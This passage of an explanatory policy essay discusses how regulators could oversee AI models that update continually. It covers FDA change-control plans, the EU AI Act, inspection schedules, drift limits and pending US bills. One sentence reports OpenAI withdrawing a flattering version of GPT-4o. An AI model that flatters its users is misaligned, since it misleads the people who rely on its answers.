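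The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, and the FDA issued its current guidance in August 2025. Most makers of AI devices still don't use them, according to a study described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that international regulators have agreed on principles for countries that want to adopt the approach. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first one.

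The first part of an FDA plan is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a developer that trains on millions of sessions can't list what the model will learn. The second part is easier to apply. A developer can commit in advance to how it will select data, which tests an update must pass, and when it will restore an earlier checkpoint.

In August 2026 the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approving medical devices built on generative AI in return for strong monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. The FDA also asked how a device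 maker should detect and respond to changes in an underlying model that another company controls. The wholesaler faces the same problem whenever its supplier releases a new checkpoint.

The questions in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are explicitly for discussion only. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the document has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

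### Regular inspections or rules for updates?

Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that locking in safety rules now would be a mistake. Many proposals rely on checks between training and deployment, and he expects the line between the two to become meaningless once a model updates every day. He says nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, so early rules could entrench an outdated approach. If governments want to evaluate developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections.

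Periodic inspections would cover changes that a single check before release would miss. But at Cursor's pace, there would be 146 checkpoints between monthly inspections and 438 between quarterly ones. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so a quarterly inspection would probably have missed it. Checks before release remain useful for now, because large gains in ability still come mostly from new named versions.

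Patel's objection is strongest against rules that specify a test or moment. Regulators could instead set rules for how a developer changes its model, which Wilf-Townsend suggests as one option. The Oxford essay proposes several such rules, including detailed logs of what a model learned and a limit on how far it may drift from the version that testers evaluated.

For example, a regulator could require a new full evaluation whenever a model's behaviour has changed on more than 1% of a fixed set of test tasks. If each update changed another 0.05%, the model would reach the limit after 20 updates, or about four days. The developer would then run about 88 full evaluations a year, with 2.6 million trials instead of 53 million. A developer that updated more cautiously would need fewer evaluations. However, a rare but dangerous change might affect none of the test tasks, so the regulator would still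 need incident reports and surprise inspections. The Oxford essay acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

The FDA approved individual plans first, and the law and general guidance came later. This suggests that regulators can start before they know exactly what the rules should be. Starting this way is easier for a mole detector than for a general-purpose model, but a regulator could begin with a few uses where harm is easy to define.

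The main US proposals of late 2026, none of which is law, would check AI models at different stages. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. If each updated checkpoint of a model that learns from its users counted as a new model under an approval rule, a company updating at Cursor's pace would need 1,752 approvals a year. Otherwise, a model could change a great deal after its only approval. Evaluators inside the company could follow the updates as they happened if they had access to the training data and test results.
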